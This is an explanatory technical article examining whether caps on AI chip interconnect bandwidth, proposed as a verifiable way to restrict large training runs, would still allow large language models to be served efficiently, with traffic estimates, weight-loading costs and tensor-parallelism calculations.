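# Can AI chips with capped interconnect bandwidth still serve large models well?

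## The premise behind bandwidth caps, and the background needed to test it

Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which AI chips can send data to one another. Developers connect thousands of chips to train a large model, and usually far fewer to run the finished model for its users, which engineers call inference or serving. Since 2023, a US government agency and several groups of researchers have suggested capping interconnect bandwidth as a way to govern AI. A cap might stop an operator from training a powerful new model while still letting the same chips serve existing ones, and an inspector could check it without seeing anyone's code or data. The idea assumes that serving a large model, unlike training one, does not need heavy communication between chips.

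Whether the serving half of that premise holds depends on where the cap applies. A company that serves a large model runs many copies of it, each on its own group of chips. Almost no data needs to pass between copies, because each one answers its own users. Within a copy, the chips exchange data many times for every word of the answer. A cap on traffic into and out of a group large enough to hold a whole copy can therefore leave serving nearly unaffected, while the same limit in gigabytes per second on each chip could severely impair it.

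### How a large model runs on many chips

An AI chip, or accelerator, does many multiplications in parallel. Most are GPUs, a type of chip originally designed for graphics. Each has very fast memory in the same package and links to other chips. According to NVIDIA, the largest maker, its newest data-centre chip, Rubin, has 288 GB of memory, which the processor can read at 19.2 TB/s.

A language model consists mostly of numbers called parameters, or weights, which must be in memory before a chip can use them. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion of them. At two bytes each, they fill 810 GB. An NVIDIA H100, the standard chip of 2023 and 2024, holds 80 GB, so a server with eight H100s is too small, and the weights alone need at least eleven. Three Rubin chips would just hold them. Operators can shrink the weights by storing each in one byte or half a byte, but models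 have grown too, and some now have a trillion parameters or more. Operators also have reason to use more chips than the minimum, because the extra chips add memory for users' conversations and let the system read the weights in parallel.

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers in sequence, and each layer has its own weights. Answering a request has two stages. In prefill, the model reads the whole input at once, so thousands of tokens can go through each layer together. In decode, it produces the output one token at a time, and every new token needs another pass through all the layers because it depends on the one before. For each token read so far, the model keeps intermediate results, called keys and values, that it uses to produce the next token. This store, the KV cache, grows with the length of the conversation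 and takes up memory alongside the weights.

Users notice the delay between successive tokens, called the time per output token. At 50 milliseconds, a user sees 20 tokens per second. Operators care just as much about batch size, the number of conversations that a group of chips processes together. A Rubin chip takes 15 milliseconds to read its full memory once. If that memory were full of weights and the chip were serving one user, each read would produce one token. With 200 users in the batch, the same read would produce 200 tokens, though the chip would also have to fit 200 KV caches in memory and read them. Large batches make decode cheap, but they also multiply the traffic between chips, because each conversation has its own intermediate results to send.

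Two ways of dividing a model produce most of this traffic. Tensor parallelism splits each layer's arithmetic across several chips, which must combine their results within every layer. Expert parallelism is used for mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, whose layers contain many sub-networks (experts), only a few of which process each token. It places different experts on different chips, so each token's data must be sent to its experts and back in every such layer. In both cases, a slow link lengthens every layer of every decode step unless the operator can give the chips other work while they wait.

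Chip makers now design for the communication that serving large models requires. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* states that the company chose the network layout of its new generation for the communication demands of reasoning models. Its inference chip, the TPU 8i, comes in groups of 1,152 with fast links among them, according to StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish*. Google has an interest in making its network sound necessary, but it would be odd to spend money on such a network if serving needed little traffic at every level.

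### Link speeds, and two traps in the units

Most clusters have two networks. Very fast scale-up links, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, connect chips within a server or rack, while slower scale-out links connect servers or racks to each other. An H100 can send about 450 GB/s over its scale-up links and 50 GB/s over its scale-out links. Later systems have raised both speeds. They have also extended the fast network from a single server to a whole rack or beyond, which matters more for anyone drawing a boundary between the two networks.

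| Chip | Chips joined by scale-up links | Scale-up, GB/s per direction | Scale-out, GB/s per direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 8 (usual server) | 450 | 50 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra | 72 | 900 | 100 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 72 | 1,500 | 225 |
| Google TPU 8t (training chip) | 9,600 | 1,200 or 2,400 | 50 |

The Blackwell Ultra figures come from StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*. For Rubin, NVIDIA announced 3.6 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth at CES 2026, counting both directions, and now lists 3 TB/s. The Google figures derive from ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*, which lists 19.2 Tbit/s for scale-up and 400 Gbit/s for scale-out without specifying whether these count one direction or both. The table therefore shows two values for scale-up, and it treats the scale-out figure as one direction,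 as is usual for network ports. Google Cloud describes the scale-up speed as double that of the previous generation. At that pace, a cap fixed in gigabytes per second soon becomes a smaller fraction of the bandwidth new chips would otherwise have.

Moving 288 GB, the contents of one Rubin chip's memory, takes about a fifth of a second over the chip's scale-up links and about 1.3 seconds over its scale-out links. At 1 GB/s it takes nearly five minutes, and at 1 Mb/s almost 27 days. People have proposed both of these last two speeds as caps.

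Those two caps also show the first way the units can mislead. Network engineers usually count bits (lowercase b) and chip designers usually count bytes (uppercase B), with eight bits to the byte. A cap of 1 GB/s is therefore 8,000 times looser than one of 1 Mb/s, although the prefixes alone suggest a factor of 1,000. Specialists confuse the units too. StorageReview's comparison of NVIDIA's two racks lists the older scale-out card at 800 Gb/s and the newer one at "1.6 TB/s". The second figure almost certainly should be in terabits, since NVIDIA lists only 0.45 TB/s of outside networking per Rubin chip, with both directions added together.

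The second mistake is to confuse bandwidth in one direction with the total for both. NVIDIA's headline figure of 900 GB/s for the H100's NVLink is the total, while the table's 450 GB/s is the bandwidth each way. A reader who makes both mistakes is off by a factor of 16. A legal text has to specify whether its limit applies to each direction or to the sum, because a limit on the sum permits only half the speed each way that the same limit on each direction would.

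### Two kinds of cap, and who proposed them

A per-chip cap limits each chip's total link speed, regardless of which chips it connects to. The US export rule of October 2022 used a threshold of this type. Such a cap applies to traffic within one copy of a model as well as traffic between copies, so it directly affects tensor and expert parallelism.

A pod cap instead limits only the traffic that crosses the edge of a pod, which is a set of chips with fast links among themselves. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, floated the idea in October 2023. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS asked for technical proposals that would let it exempt some chips from its controls, provided that buyers could not combine large numbers of them to train large models. Its example was a product with up to 256 accelerators that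 could not communicate with the outside faster than 1 GB/s "in at least one of the input or output direction". The devices might recognise one another by cryptographic signatures, with the keys stored in tamperproof silicon. BIS wanted to leave room for training at small and medium scale, and its request did not mention serving.

Three months later, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US policy research organisation, developed the idea under the name "Fixed Set". The manufacturer or regulator authorises a particular set of chips to communicate at full speed, and the hardware restricts their bandwidth to anything else. A year later, in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) described an adjustable cap alongside the fixed set. With an adjustable cap, an authority could raise or lower the number of chips that may connect,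 or their total bandwidth, according to what the owner has permission to do. They noted that chips in large clusters fail fairly often, and that a fixed set would also restrict connections to their replacements. They also warned that an owner who managed to tamper with a few devices could use them as a bridge between pods, without breaking the protection on every chip.

Both of those designs need new hardware or firmware. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, described a version for chips already in use. It is meant for two governments that have agreed to forgo large training runs but do not trust each other. Special network equipment at the edge of each pod of perhaps 128 chips would have a physical switch with two settings, ordinary speed (say 400 Gb/s) and very low speed (say 1 Mb/s). Cameras and occasional inspections would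 confirm which setting is in use. They aimed to make large training runs about 100 times slower, which they thought would deter a violator even though training would still be possible. The drawbacks are that inspectors need access to the data centre and a government that leaves the agreement can flip the switches back.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) state the premise most plainly in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a project that Scher supervised. During training, each copy of the model processes different data and computes gradients, the corrections to its weights. The copies must then pool these corrections. Because there is one for every parameter, the traffic grows with the size of the model. Serving, they write, "does not require copies of the model to talk to each other". Only tokens have to enter and leave, at a couple of bytes each.

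This claim is more careful than "serving needs little bandwidth". Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that both training and serving involve heavy communication among the dozens or low hundreds of chips that share one copy of a model. Scher and Thiergart add that a regulator could prevent the serving of very large models by confining chips to pods of four. By the proponents' own account, then, a pod cap leaves serving unharmed only if the pod is big enough for the model, and the right size depends on how operators divide their models across chips.

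*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) reviews the feasibility of 20 mechanisms. Ansari rated limits built into chips as "speculative", the lowest of four grades, and rated limits imposed by outside infrastructure higher. According to Ansari, nobody has published a calculation of how low a bandwidth limit must be to stop frontier training, or how high it must be to spare lawful scientific and industrial supercomputing. Ansari also cites rapid progress in training methods that need little communication, which could undermine the premise that frontier training needs high bandwidth.

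Ansari's complaint that such work is absent is a little too strong, but on serving it seems largely fair. Scher and Thiergart had published an example calculation for one model in 2024, though they called its results illustrative. Three months after Ansari's review, Sarbakysh and Moskvin added measurements, using four older A100 chips in two servers and models small enough to run on one or two chips. Neither work examines how a cap would affect a very large MoE model spread over dozens of chips, the case that matters most to a commercial operator. O'Gara, Kulp and their co-authors also left open what pod size and outside bandwidth would be right.

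### What counts as serving well

A model can run under almost any bandwidth cap if the operator accepts slower answers, smaller batches or a smaller model, so a report that inference "still works" under a cap is not very informative. A more useful measure is the number of tokens per second each chip produces while meeting a stated speed target for each user. The measure should include both throughput and speed because operators can trade one for the other by changing the batch size. An NVIDIA datasheet distributed by the hardware company PNY plots this trade-off, with tokens per second per megawatt on one axis and tokens per second per user on the other.

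A hypothetical example shows how a bandwidth cap can make serving a model slower and more expensive. Sixteen chips serve a batch of 320 conversations at 50 milliseconds per output token, which makes 6,400 tokens per second, or 400 per chip. If a chip costs $2 an hour, a million tokens cost about $1.39. If slower links add 25 milliseconds to every step, each chip produces 267 tokens per second, a million tokens cost $2.08, and every user waits 50% longer for each token. If the product has to stay at 50 milliseconds, the operator must shrink the batch until each step fits, and the cost per token rises further. If the links are slow enough, reading the weights and waiting for the links take up the full 50 milliseconds, and even the smallest batch misses the target.

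Cost per token cannot be the only yardstick, because it also matters which products remain possible under a cap. Overnight document summarisation tolerates long delays, but a voice assistant does not, and neither does a coding agent that produces thousands of tokens before its user sees a result. NVIDIA's projections for its newest hardware range from a free tier, with a model of 235 billion parameters and 32,000 tokens in the KV cache, to an "ultra" tier priced at $150, with a model of 2 trillion parameters and 400,000 tokens. A cap could easily leave the free tier viable but rule out the ultra tier.

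How large a loss an operator can tolerate depends on its competition. NVIDIA claims that Rubin racks serve one large MoE model, Kimi K2 Thinking, at a tenth of the cost per token of the previous-generation Blackwell racks. This is a vendor's figure for a favourable case, but if it is even roughly right, a cap that doubled the cost of serving would cancel only part of one generation's improvement. The capped operator would still pay twice as much per token as a rival with the same chips and no cap.

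## What crosses the edge of a pod when it serves users

If a pod holds a whole copy of the model, only requests and replies need to cross its edge when it serves users. This traffic can be estimated as the number of tokens entering or leaving each second times the bytes per token, plus an allowance for encryption and for message headers and labels (framing). Input and output need separate estimates because a pod can usually process input tokens much faster than it can generate output tokens.

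The number of bytes per token is easy to estimate. Llama 3.1 405B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits, or a little over two bytes, are enough to identify any one of them. A token sent as ordinary text averages about four bytes. The number of tokens per second is much harder to estimate because it depends on the model, the chips, the serving software and how much of the work is prefill. Published estimates of this traffic differ mainly because they use different token rates.

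### Three estimates for text

Scher and Thiergart scaled up Meta's finding that 16 H100s could prefill about 5,000 tokens per second with Llama 3.1 405B. A pod of 128 chips would prefill about 40,000 tokens per second, which at 17 bits per token is 85 KB/s coming in. Decode is slower, at about 1,000 tokens per second on 16 chips, so they estimated 17 KB/s going out for the pod.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin used DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. They assumed that each of 72 chips handles 10,000 tokens per second at two bytes per token, which comes to about 1.4 MB/s of token traffic.

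*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief by Lucid Computing, a company that works on verifying how data centres use their chips, gives the highest of the three estimates. It assumes that a pod is one NVIDIA GB200 rack of 72 chips, serving an MoE model with 6 trillion parameters, 400 billion of which are used for each token. The total is the company's guess at the size of Anthropic's Fable. The rack could prefill 450,000 tokens per second, which is 1.8 MB/s of raw text, or 5 to 6 MB/s after tripling it to allow for encryption, framing and retries. Replies would add 1 to 2 MB/s of outgoing traffic. These figures are best treated as rough engineering estimates, because an AI model, Claude, generated the appendix that contains them, and the company has not yet built the design or tested it against attacks.

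| Estimate | Pod | Tokens in per second | Bytes per token | Raw text in | Per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 H100s | 40,000 | 2.1 | 85 KB/s | 0.7 KB/s |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 72 chips | 720,000 | 2 | 1.4 MB/s | 20 KB/s |
| Lucid Computing | 72 GB200 chips | 450,000 | 4 | 1.8 MB/s | 25 KB/s |

Per chip, the other two estimates are 30 to 40 times the lowest, which is for Llama 3.1 405B. For DeepSeek-R1, most of the gap comes from the model itself. Llama uses all its parameters for every token, while DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion, so a chip can process many more tokens. In NVIDIA's April 2026 results on MLPerf, an industry benchmark of serving speed, the same GB300 chips produced 259 to 271 tokens per second each with Llama and 8,064 to 9,821 with DeepSeek-R1. A model's total size is therefore a poor guide to its traffic at the edge of the pod, since DeepSeek-R1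 is the larger model and still produces more than 30 times as much traffic per chip. Lucid Computing's hypothetical model needs about as much arithmetic per token as Llama, so its higher figure must come from newer chips, optimistic assumptions about how busy they are, and counting four bytes per token.

One of those assumptions is wrong. Lucid Computing assumes that the rack runs at 360 PFLOP/s, or 50% of a 720 PFLOP/s peak (one PFLOP/s is a thousand trillion arithmetic operations per second). NVIDIA lists that peak for this rack at 8-bit precision, but the figure assumes sparsity, a feature that doubles the arithmetic rate when half the weights in every small group are zero. NVIDIA states this assumption for the successor rack, which has the same rating. Operators seldom serve large models with sparsity. *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, a specification page from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis,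 lists 5,000 TFLOP/s per chip without it, or 360 PFLOP/s for the rack's 72 chips. Lucid Computing's estimate therefore uses the full peak rate, which no serving system sustains. At half the correct peak, the rack prefills 225,000 tokens per second and takes in 0.9 MB/s of raw text.

That error overstates the demand from one very large model, so a cap based on it would be too loose. Smaller models raise the demand. In LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025), the developers of the serving software SGLang measured 26,156 input tokens and 13,386 output tokens per second per chip for DeepSeek's models, with inputs of 2,000 tokens. At that input rate, a full rack doing only prefill would take in 1.9 million tokens per second, which is 3.8 MB/s at two bytes per token or 7.5 MB/s as plain text, before any overhead. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's 10,000 tokens per second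 is therefore a reasonable average for a mixed load, but too low for a pod that specialises in prefill.

Scher and Thiergart's proposed cap of 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s) also looks low, although they meant it as an upper bound on what serving needs. They checked it against training, in which the same 128 chips read 131,072 tokens every 6.2 seconds, or 45 KB/s. But training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as prefill, so chips that can train at that pace should be able to prefill about 135 KB/s of tokens, which exceeds the cap.

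All of these rates are rising. NVIDIA reports that, in the benchmark's server scenario, better software alone raised DeepSeek-R1's throughput on GB300 racks by a factor of 2.77 in six months. NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists a preview result of 1,183,327 tokens per second for the same model on 72 Vera Rubin chips, or about 16,400 per chip.

Even so, the premise holds for plain text. Tripling the 7.5 MB/s to allow for overhead gives about 23 MB/s for the whole rack. The rack's 72 scale-out network cards can together send 3.6 TB/s, more than 150,000 times as much.

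A careless message format can use far more bandwidth than the text itself. Many services stream each token of a reply in its own message. If each message adds 200 bytes, the 100,000 output tokens per second that Lucid Computing expects from its rack take up 20 MB/s instead of 0.4 MB/s. The operator can avoid most of this overhead by sending only token IDs across the edge of the pod and having ordinary servers outside format the messages.

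### Repeated conversations and outside tools

In long conversations, a pod often receives more tokens than it processes. Many services resend the entire conversation with each turn, so the old text crosses the edge again even though the pod still has the KV cache from the previous turn and processes only the new text. An estimate based on prefill speed leaves out this resent text because it assumes that the pod processes every token it receives.

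Coding agents are an extreme case. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets* draws on 393 recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each with at least 20 requests. The median request had 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. In an illustrative session built to match this profile, 92.6% of the input came from the cache, so the pod had to process about one in every 13.5 input tokens that arrived.

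At that ratio, the 1.8 MB/s of raw text for Lucid Computing's rack becomes 24 MB/s, or about 73 MB/s with the threefold allowance. Both figures are below the company's proposed cap of 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s). Scher and Thiergart's pod would need more than 1.1 MB/s, about nine times their proposed cap of 125 KB/s. Delay would also be a problem under that cap, because a single request of median size takes 2.4 seconds to cross the link, even at 17 bits per token and with no other traffic.

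If each user's requests always return to the same pod, the pod can keep the text of the conversation so that only new text crosses the edge. Compression would reduce the traffic further. Scher and Thiergart think tokens could be compressed to less than one bit each, but this seems optimistic for ordinary prose and would probably require a language model at both ends of the link.

Lucid Computing's design cannot send a conversation back to the pod that holds its cache. Its router assigns each request to a random pod, so that an operator who is secretly training a model cannot direct data from one pod to another. A conversation therefore keeps reaching pods that have no cache for it, and each of them has to prefill the whole text again. The company counts the extra text as ordinary prefill, and its traffic estimate still holds because a pod cannot prefill faster than its chips allow. But with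 a 92.6% hit rate, losing the cache multiplies the prefill work by 13.5, which for this kind of product is a far heavier penalty than the bandwidth cap. Copying the cache from another pod would avoid the recomputation, but a KV cache is much larger than the text it came from. Lucid Computing concedes that random routing probably hurts performance and that the size of the effect needs more research.

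Agents also use tools to search the web, run code, and open files and browsers. Lucid Computing's rules forbid doing any of this inside a pod. Instead, the model writes a short structured description of the action, and the pod sends it out as part of the reply. A program outside the pod carries out the action and returns the result as a new request through the router. If a tool could open its own internet connection from inside the pod, it would bypass the router, and the cap would need room for any web pages, software packages or datasets the tool downloaded.

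The company calls this the most burdensome of its requirements for model developers. It expects little trouble with text generation, classification or embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text, mostly for search). It expects much more disruption where developers debug interactively, connect the model directly to a database, run tools beside the model or fine-tune it in place. The rule is probably tolerable for commercial agents. Claude Code, for instance, already runs its tools on the user's computer. The descriptions of tool calls are tiny, but every call leads to another request, which is one reason the recorded sessions have so much input and so little output.

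### Getting the model into the pod

Before a pod can serve users, its operator has to load the model's weights, which are far larger than the requests. At Scher and Thiergart's cap of 125 KB/s, loading the 810 GB of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days, and they acknowledge that applying the cap this naively would make the chips unusable. Under Lucid Computing's cap, which is a thousand times looser, its 6-trillion-parameter model would still take 13 hours to load at one byte per parameter. Without a cap, the rack's network cards could receive the same 6 TB in under two seconds if storage kept up.

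Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran into this on a small scale when loading a model exceeded the 1 MB/s limit they chose for their test servers. The proposals for dealing with it differ in how much they slow the operator.

Scher and Thiergart would use their physical switch to restore full speed for a short window at set times, for example once every 48 hours. At 400 Gb/s, Llama 405B then loads in about 16 seconds. But a new version of the model, or an urgent correction to the old one, may have to wait two days. A pod that crashes an hour after the window closes and loses the contents of its memory stays out of service for 47 hours, unless inspectors agree to an extra window. The operator also cannot move pods from one model to another as demand changes during the day. The window has to be short because an operator secretly training a model could use it to exchange a full set of gradients, and low-communication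 training needs such exchanges only occasionally.

A checked loading server, one of the remedies that Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe, is more convenient for the operator. The weights first go to a server that the inspectors trust. The inspectors confirm that the operator may run the model, and the server then sends it to the pods at high speed. If the server stores approved models, the operator can recover from a crash or switch models almost as quickly as today, and only new versions have to wait for the check. However, the operator must leave the weights, its most valuable secret, on a machine that someone else partly controls. A company under domestic supervision might accept this, but two rival governments would find it much harder.

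Averaging the limit over time helps only if the average is high enough. Lucid Computing averages its cap over 60 seconds, which smooths out bursts of requests but doesn't help with a model load that lasts 13 hours. One of Sarbakysh and Moskvin's alerts triggers at 2 GB in an hour, and loading Llama 405B without triggering it would take 17 days. A pod needs a weekly average of about 10 MB/s for the weights alone to replace a 6 TB model once a week, or about 70 MB/s to replace it daily. An operator who wanted to train could use the same allowance to send gradients.

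Loading a new model in the background would avoid some of the lost time. A GB200 rack has 17 TB of memory attached to its ordinary processors, according to NVIDIA, in addition to the 13.4 TB on the AI chips. A new 6 TB model could load into that memory while the old one kept serving, then move onto the chips over the fast links inside the rack. If requests used 20 MB/s of Lucid Computing's cap, bringing the model into the rack would take about 16 hours, and the memory it occupied could not hold KV caches in the meantime. This memory also loses its contents in a power cut. Lucid Computing's example pod has only 4 TB of fast storage, too little for a copy of the model, so after an outage the rack would have to fetch it again through the capped link.

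Occasionally loading a model through a 1 Gb/s link is affordable. SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB200 chip costs a very large operator $1.86 per hour, so a rack that sits idle for 13 hours while a model loads wastes about $1,800. Doing this every week would take up 8% of the rack's capacity. Failures and surges in demand are a bigger worry. An operator that needs 13 hours to start another copy of a model cannot respond to a surge that lasts an afternoon, so it has to keep spare racks loaded.

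A limit on outgoing traffic alone would remove most of these drawbacks. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that loading moves data in only one direction, whereas a pod used in training must also send out its results. Fast links into the pods would then be fairly harmless, provided that they came from storage servers and no pod could send data at high speed. Scher and Thiergart also favour separate limits for the two directions, and the 2023 US request for proposals had allowed for this because it called for a limit in at least one direction.

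Some AI companies already limit outgoing traffic to protect model weights. In May 2025 Anthropic announced preliminary controls on the rate at which data can leave the computing environments that hold its weights, to make theft slower and easier to detect. Anthropic found that introducing the controls forced it to work out how data was flowing out of its internal systems, and an operator under a pod cap would have to do the same. Anthropic did not publish the rate, so its example shows only that a large commercial provider can operate under some outgoing limit. Preventing theft also requires a stricter limit than discouraging training. Scher and Thiergart point out that a ten-hour transfer may be slow enough to discourage training, but a thief would gladly wait ten hours for the weights.

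### Images, video and the one experiment

Images need far more bytes than text for the same amount of computing. Lucid Computing estimates that an image takes 50 to 150 bytes per token the model derives from it, compared with four for text. A rack that used all its prefill capacity on requests full of images would take in 30 to 60 MB/s. The company describes this as the worst legitimate case for incoming traffic and says its cap is at least twice what any legitimate load would need.

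A smaller vision model could use up that margin. On a benchmark built from an online shop's product catalogue, NVIDIA lists 1,305 samples per second for Qwen3-VL, a model with 235 billion parameters, on a rack of 72 GB300 chips, and 2,393 in a preview result on 72 Vera Rubin chips. A 125 MB/s link would allow 96 KB per sample on the older rack and 52 KB on the newer one, and many product photos are larger. The operator could shrink them on ordinary servers before they reached the pod, probably with little loss if the model reduces their resolution anyway. But Lucid Computing intends the cap to be invisible to compliant operators, and in this case it would not be.

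For the traffic that image and video generation produce, there is a measurement. Sarbakysh and Moskvin rented two servers, each with two A100 chips, joined by a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. Software on each server counted the bytes crossing the link, took a sample every 15 seconds, and averaged the results over five minutes for the charts. They tested three serving workloads:

- Llama 2 70B produced text replies of up to 1,024 tokens to prompts from a public dataset.
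- Stable Diffusion XL made images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels from short captions.
- Wan2.2 made video clips of about five seconds, with 81 frames of 480 by 832 pixels.

The training runs used for comparison were of Llama 3.1 8B and a small MoE model with 3.7 billion parameters. Both runs divided the weights across all four chips, so every pass through the model had to collect weights from the other server. The chips also exchanged gradients over the link.

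Text serving averaged about 10 kB/s between the servers. Image generation peaked near 700 kB/s, and video stayed lower because the chips computed for a long time between deliveries. Training averaged 2 to 3 GB/s, although the caption of one summary chart gives about 1 GB/s. At 2 to 3 GB/s, training used at least 200,000 times as much bandwidth as text and about 3,000 times as much as images at their peak. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe the gap for images as roughly one order of magnitude, but by their own figures it is more than three.

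The gap is real, but the absolute numbers do not carry over to a commercial pod, because the text and image tests ran at only one request every two seconds. At that rate, 700 KB/s corresponds to about 1.4 MB per image. According to NVIDIA, one B200 chip can make 2.07 images per second with the same model. A pod of 72 such chips would make 149 images per second and, at 1.4 MB each, send out 209 MB/s. That is 200 times Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit and well above Lucid Computing's. Compressing each image to 200 KB would reduce the total to 30 MB/s, which is within Lucid Computing's limit but still above Sarbakysh and Moskvin's.

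Video fits easily under Lucid Computing's cap because it is slow to generate. In NVIDIA's results, a rack of 72 GB300 chips generates only 0.655 clips per second with Wan2.2. If each clip is 2 MB, the rack sends out 1.3 MB/s, about 1% of the cap. A cap of 125 KB/s would be far too low, because the rack could send only one clip every 16 seconds when it could generate about ten in that time.

Scher and Thiergart foresaw this and suggest that most pods might produce only text, with only more closely supervised pods generating images, audio and video. If data entering and leaving a pod had separate limits, users could still send pictures to a model that replied in text. Scher and Thiergart accept that blocking generated media would be a significant drawback, but think it could be justified if the danger from unrestricted training were serious enough.

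Sarbakysh and Moskvin's thresholds have a similar problem with scale, even for text. They suggest a default limit of 1 to 10 Mb/s between nodes, but their estimate for a busy 72-chip node is 1.4 MB/s, or about 11.5 Mb/s. The operator of such a node would have to negotiate an exception, which their procedure allows.

The most important limitation is that each served model fitted inside one server. Llama 2 70B, the largest language model Sarbakysh and Moskvin served, takes up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, and a server with two A100s has 160 GB of GPU memory. The two chips exchanged partial results over the server's internal connections, so the monitored link carried only requests, replies and some housekeeping traffic. If half of Llama 2 70B had been in each of two servers, the chips would have sent intermediate results across the link for every token. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not measure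 that traffic.

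## Splitting each layer across chips

Tensor parallelism, which splits every layer across the chips, usually gives users the shortest wait between tokens because all the chips work on each token at the same time. But a cap on each chip's interconnect bandwidth slows it considerably, because the chips have to exchange results twice in every layer.

### How the chips share a layer

The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers whose length is called the hidden width. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector separately. Both blocks start by multiplying the vector by one or more weight matrices and end by multiplying the result by another.

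*Ladder-Residual* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) describes the split for two chips, with X as the vector and A and B as the block's two matrices. The first chip holds the left half of A's columns (A₁) and the top half of B's rows (B₁), and the second chip holds the rest (A₂ and B₂). The first chip computes (XA₁)B₁ and the second computes (XA₂)B₂. Each result is a full-length vector, but each number in it is only part of the final value. Adding the two results gives exactly what a single chip would have computed. *DeInfer* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the attention block works the same way. Each chip computes attention for its own share of the columns, then multiplies the result by its rows of the block's last matrix.

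The next block needs the complete vector, so the chips must first add up their partial results and give every chip the total. This operation, called an all-reduce, happens after each block, or twice per layer.

An efficient all-reduce has two passes. With N chips, each chip is responsible for adding up one Nth of the vector. In the first pass, it sends every other chip the part which that chip has to add up. In the second, it sends its finished part to all the others. Each pass takes (N − 1)/N of a vector, so for each all-reduce:

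bytes sent per chip = 2(N − 1)/N × tokens × hidden width × bytes per value

*KernelSight-LM* (2026), which presents a simulator of model serving, adds a fixed start-up delay to the same expression and reports a close fit to measured data.

### The traffic for Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a hidden width of 16,384. At 16 bits per number, one token's vector takes up 32,768 bytes. With eight chips, each chip sends 1.75 times that amount in every all-reduce. There are two all-reduces per layer, or 252 in total, so each chip sends 14.45 MB per token, while the finished token leaves the pod as two to four bytes.

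| Link speed per direction | One conversation, one token | 64 conversations, one token each | Reading an 8,000-token input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 GB/s | 0.03 ms | 2.1 ms | 0.26 s |
| 50 GB/s | 0.3 ms | 18.5 ms | 2.3 s |
| 1 GB/s | 14.5 ms | 0.92 s | 1.9 minutes |
| 1 Gb/s (0.125 GB/s) | 116 ms | 7.4 s | 15 minutes |

These times cover only the transfer, at the link's full rated speed. Eight H100s can hold this model if each weight takes one byte, and each chip then needs about 15 ms to read its share of the weights. At 450 GB/s, the exchange adds little to a decode step for 64 conversations. At 50 GB/s, the exchange takes longer than reading the weights, but the step still fits within the 50 ms target. At 1 GB/s, only about two conversations fit within the target, and at 1 Gb/s, none do.

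A bandwidth cap slows prefill sooner than decoding, since each prefill pass handles thousands of tokens. At the per-chip rate Meta measured on 16 H100s, eight H100s would take roughly 3.2 seconds to process an 8,000-token input. Links of 50 GB/s would add about two seconds.

### Delay that more bandwidth does not remove

Every all-reduce also adds a fixed delay, because the chips have to start the operation and wait for one another. In *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) fitted a model to measurements on H100 servers. They found a start-up delay of 5.9 microseconds inside a server and 26.5 microseconds between servers, plus a microsecond or two for each round of messages. Over 252 all-reduces, the start-up delays alone add 1.5 ms per token inside a server and 6.7 ms between servers.

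When the batch has few conversations, this fixed delay is longer than the transfer time. For Llama 405B, the two are equal at about 46 conversations on a 450 GB/s link inside a server, and at about 23 on a 50 GB/s link between servers. A test with one or two users could therefore make a 50 GB/s cap look harmless, even though it would considerably slow a busy commercial service. Under a 1 GB/s cap, the transfer time is longer than the fixed delay even with a single conversation.

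Han and Qu (2026), in *Decomposing Runtime, Kernel, and Quantization Speedups via a Matched FP16 Intermediate*, encountered the fixed delay on four RTX A5000 workstation chips. They tested the exchange between two chips over both NVLink and PCIe, the slower general-purpose connection inside a computer. The two links delivered similar speeds at the message sizes that decode produces for an 8-billion-parameter model. When they split the model over all four chips, the gain fell well short of a doubling, and they attribute about 80% of the shortfall in time per token to coordination among the chips.

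The software that runs the exchange also matters. *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025) tested all-reduces between the servers of a supercomputer. For messages of 512 KB to 1 MB, NVIDIA's standard communication library took 1.5 to 2 times as long as an alternative from the supercomputer's maker. An operator with slow links could recover some of the lost time by using a faster library, but only the part due to latency.

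### The same model on fast and slow links

Communication takes up a good deal of time even on fast links. Mirzaei and Mitra (2026), in *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference*, found that it could account for 30 to 40% of decode time on eight A100s joined by NVLink. *A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network* (2026) reports up to 19% of decode time and 49% of prefill time on eight H200s. The switches in that system add up the partial results, so each chip sends its vector only once (8.3 MB per token in the Llama example). In *SiFAR* (2026), skipping the all-reduces made Qwen3.5-397B 21% faster on eight chips. The model's output would be wrong without the sums, so this is only an upper limit on what a perfect network could gain in that test.

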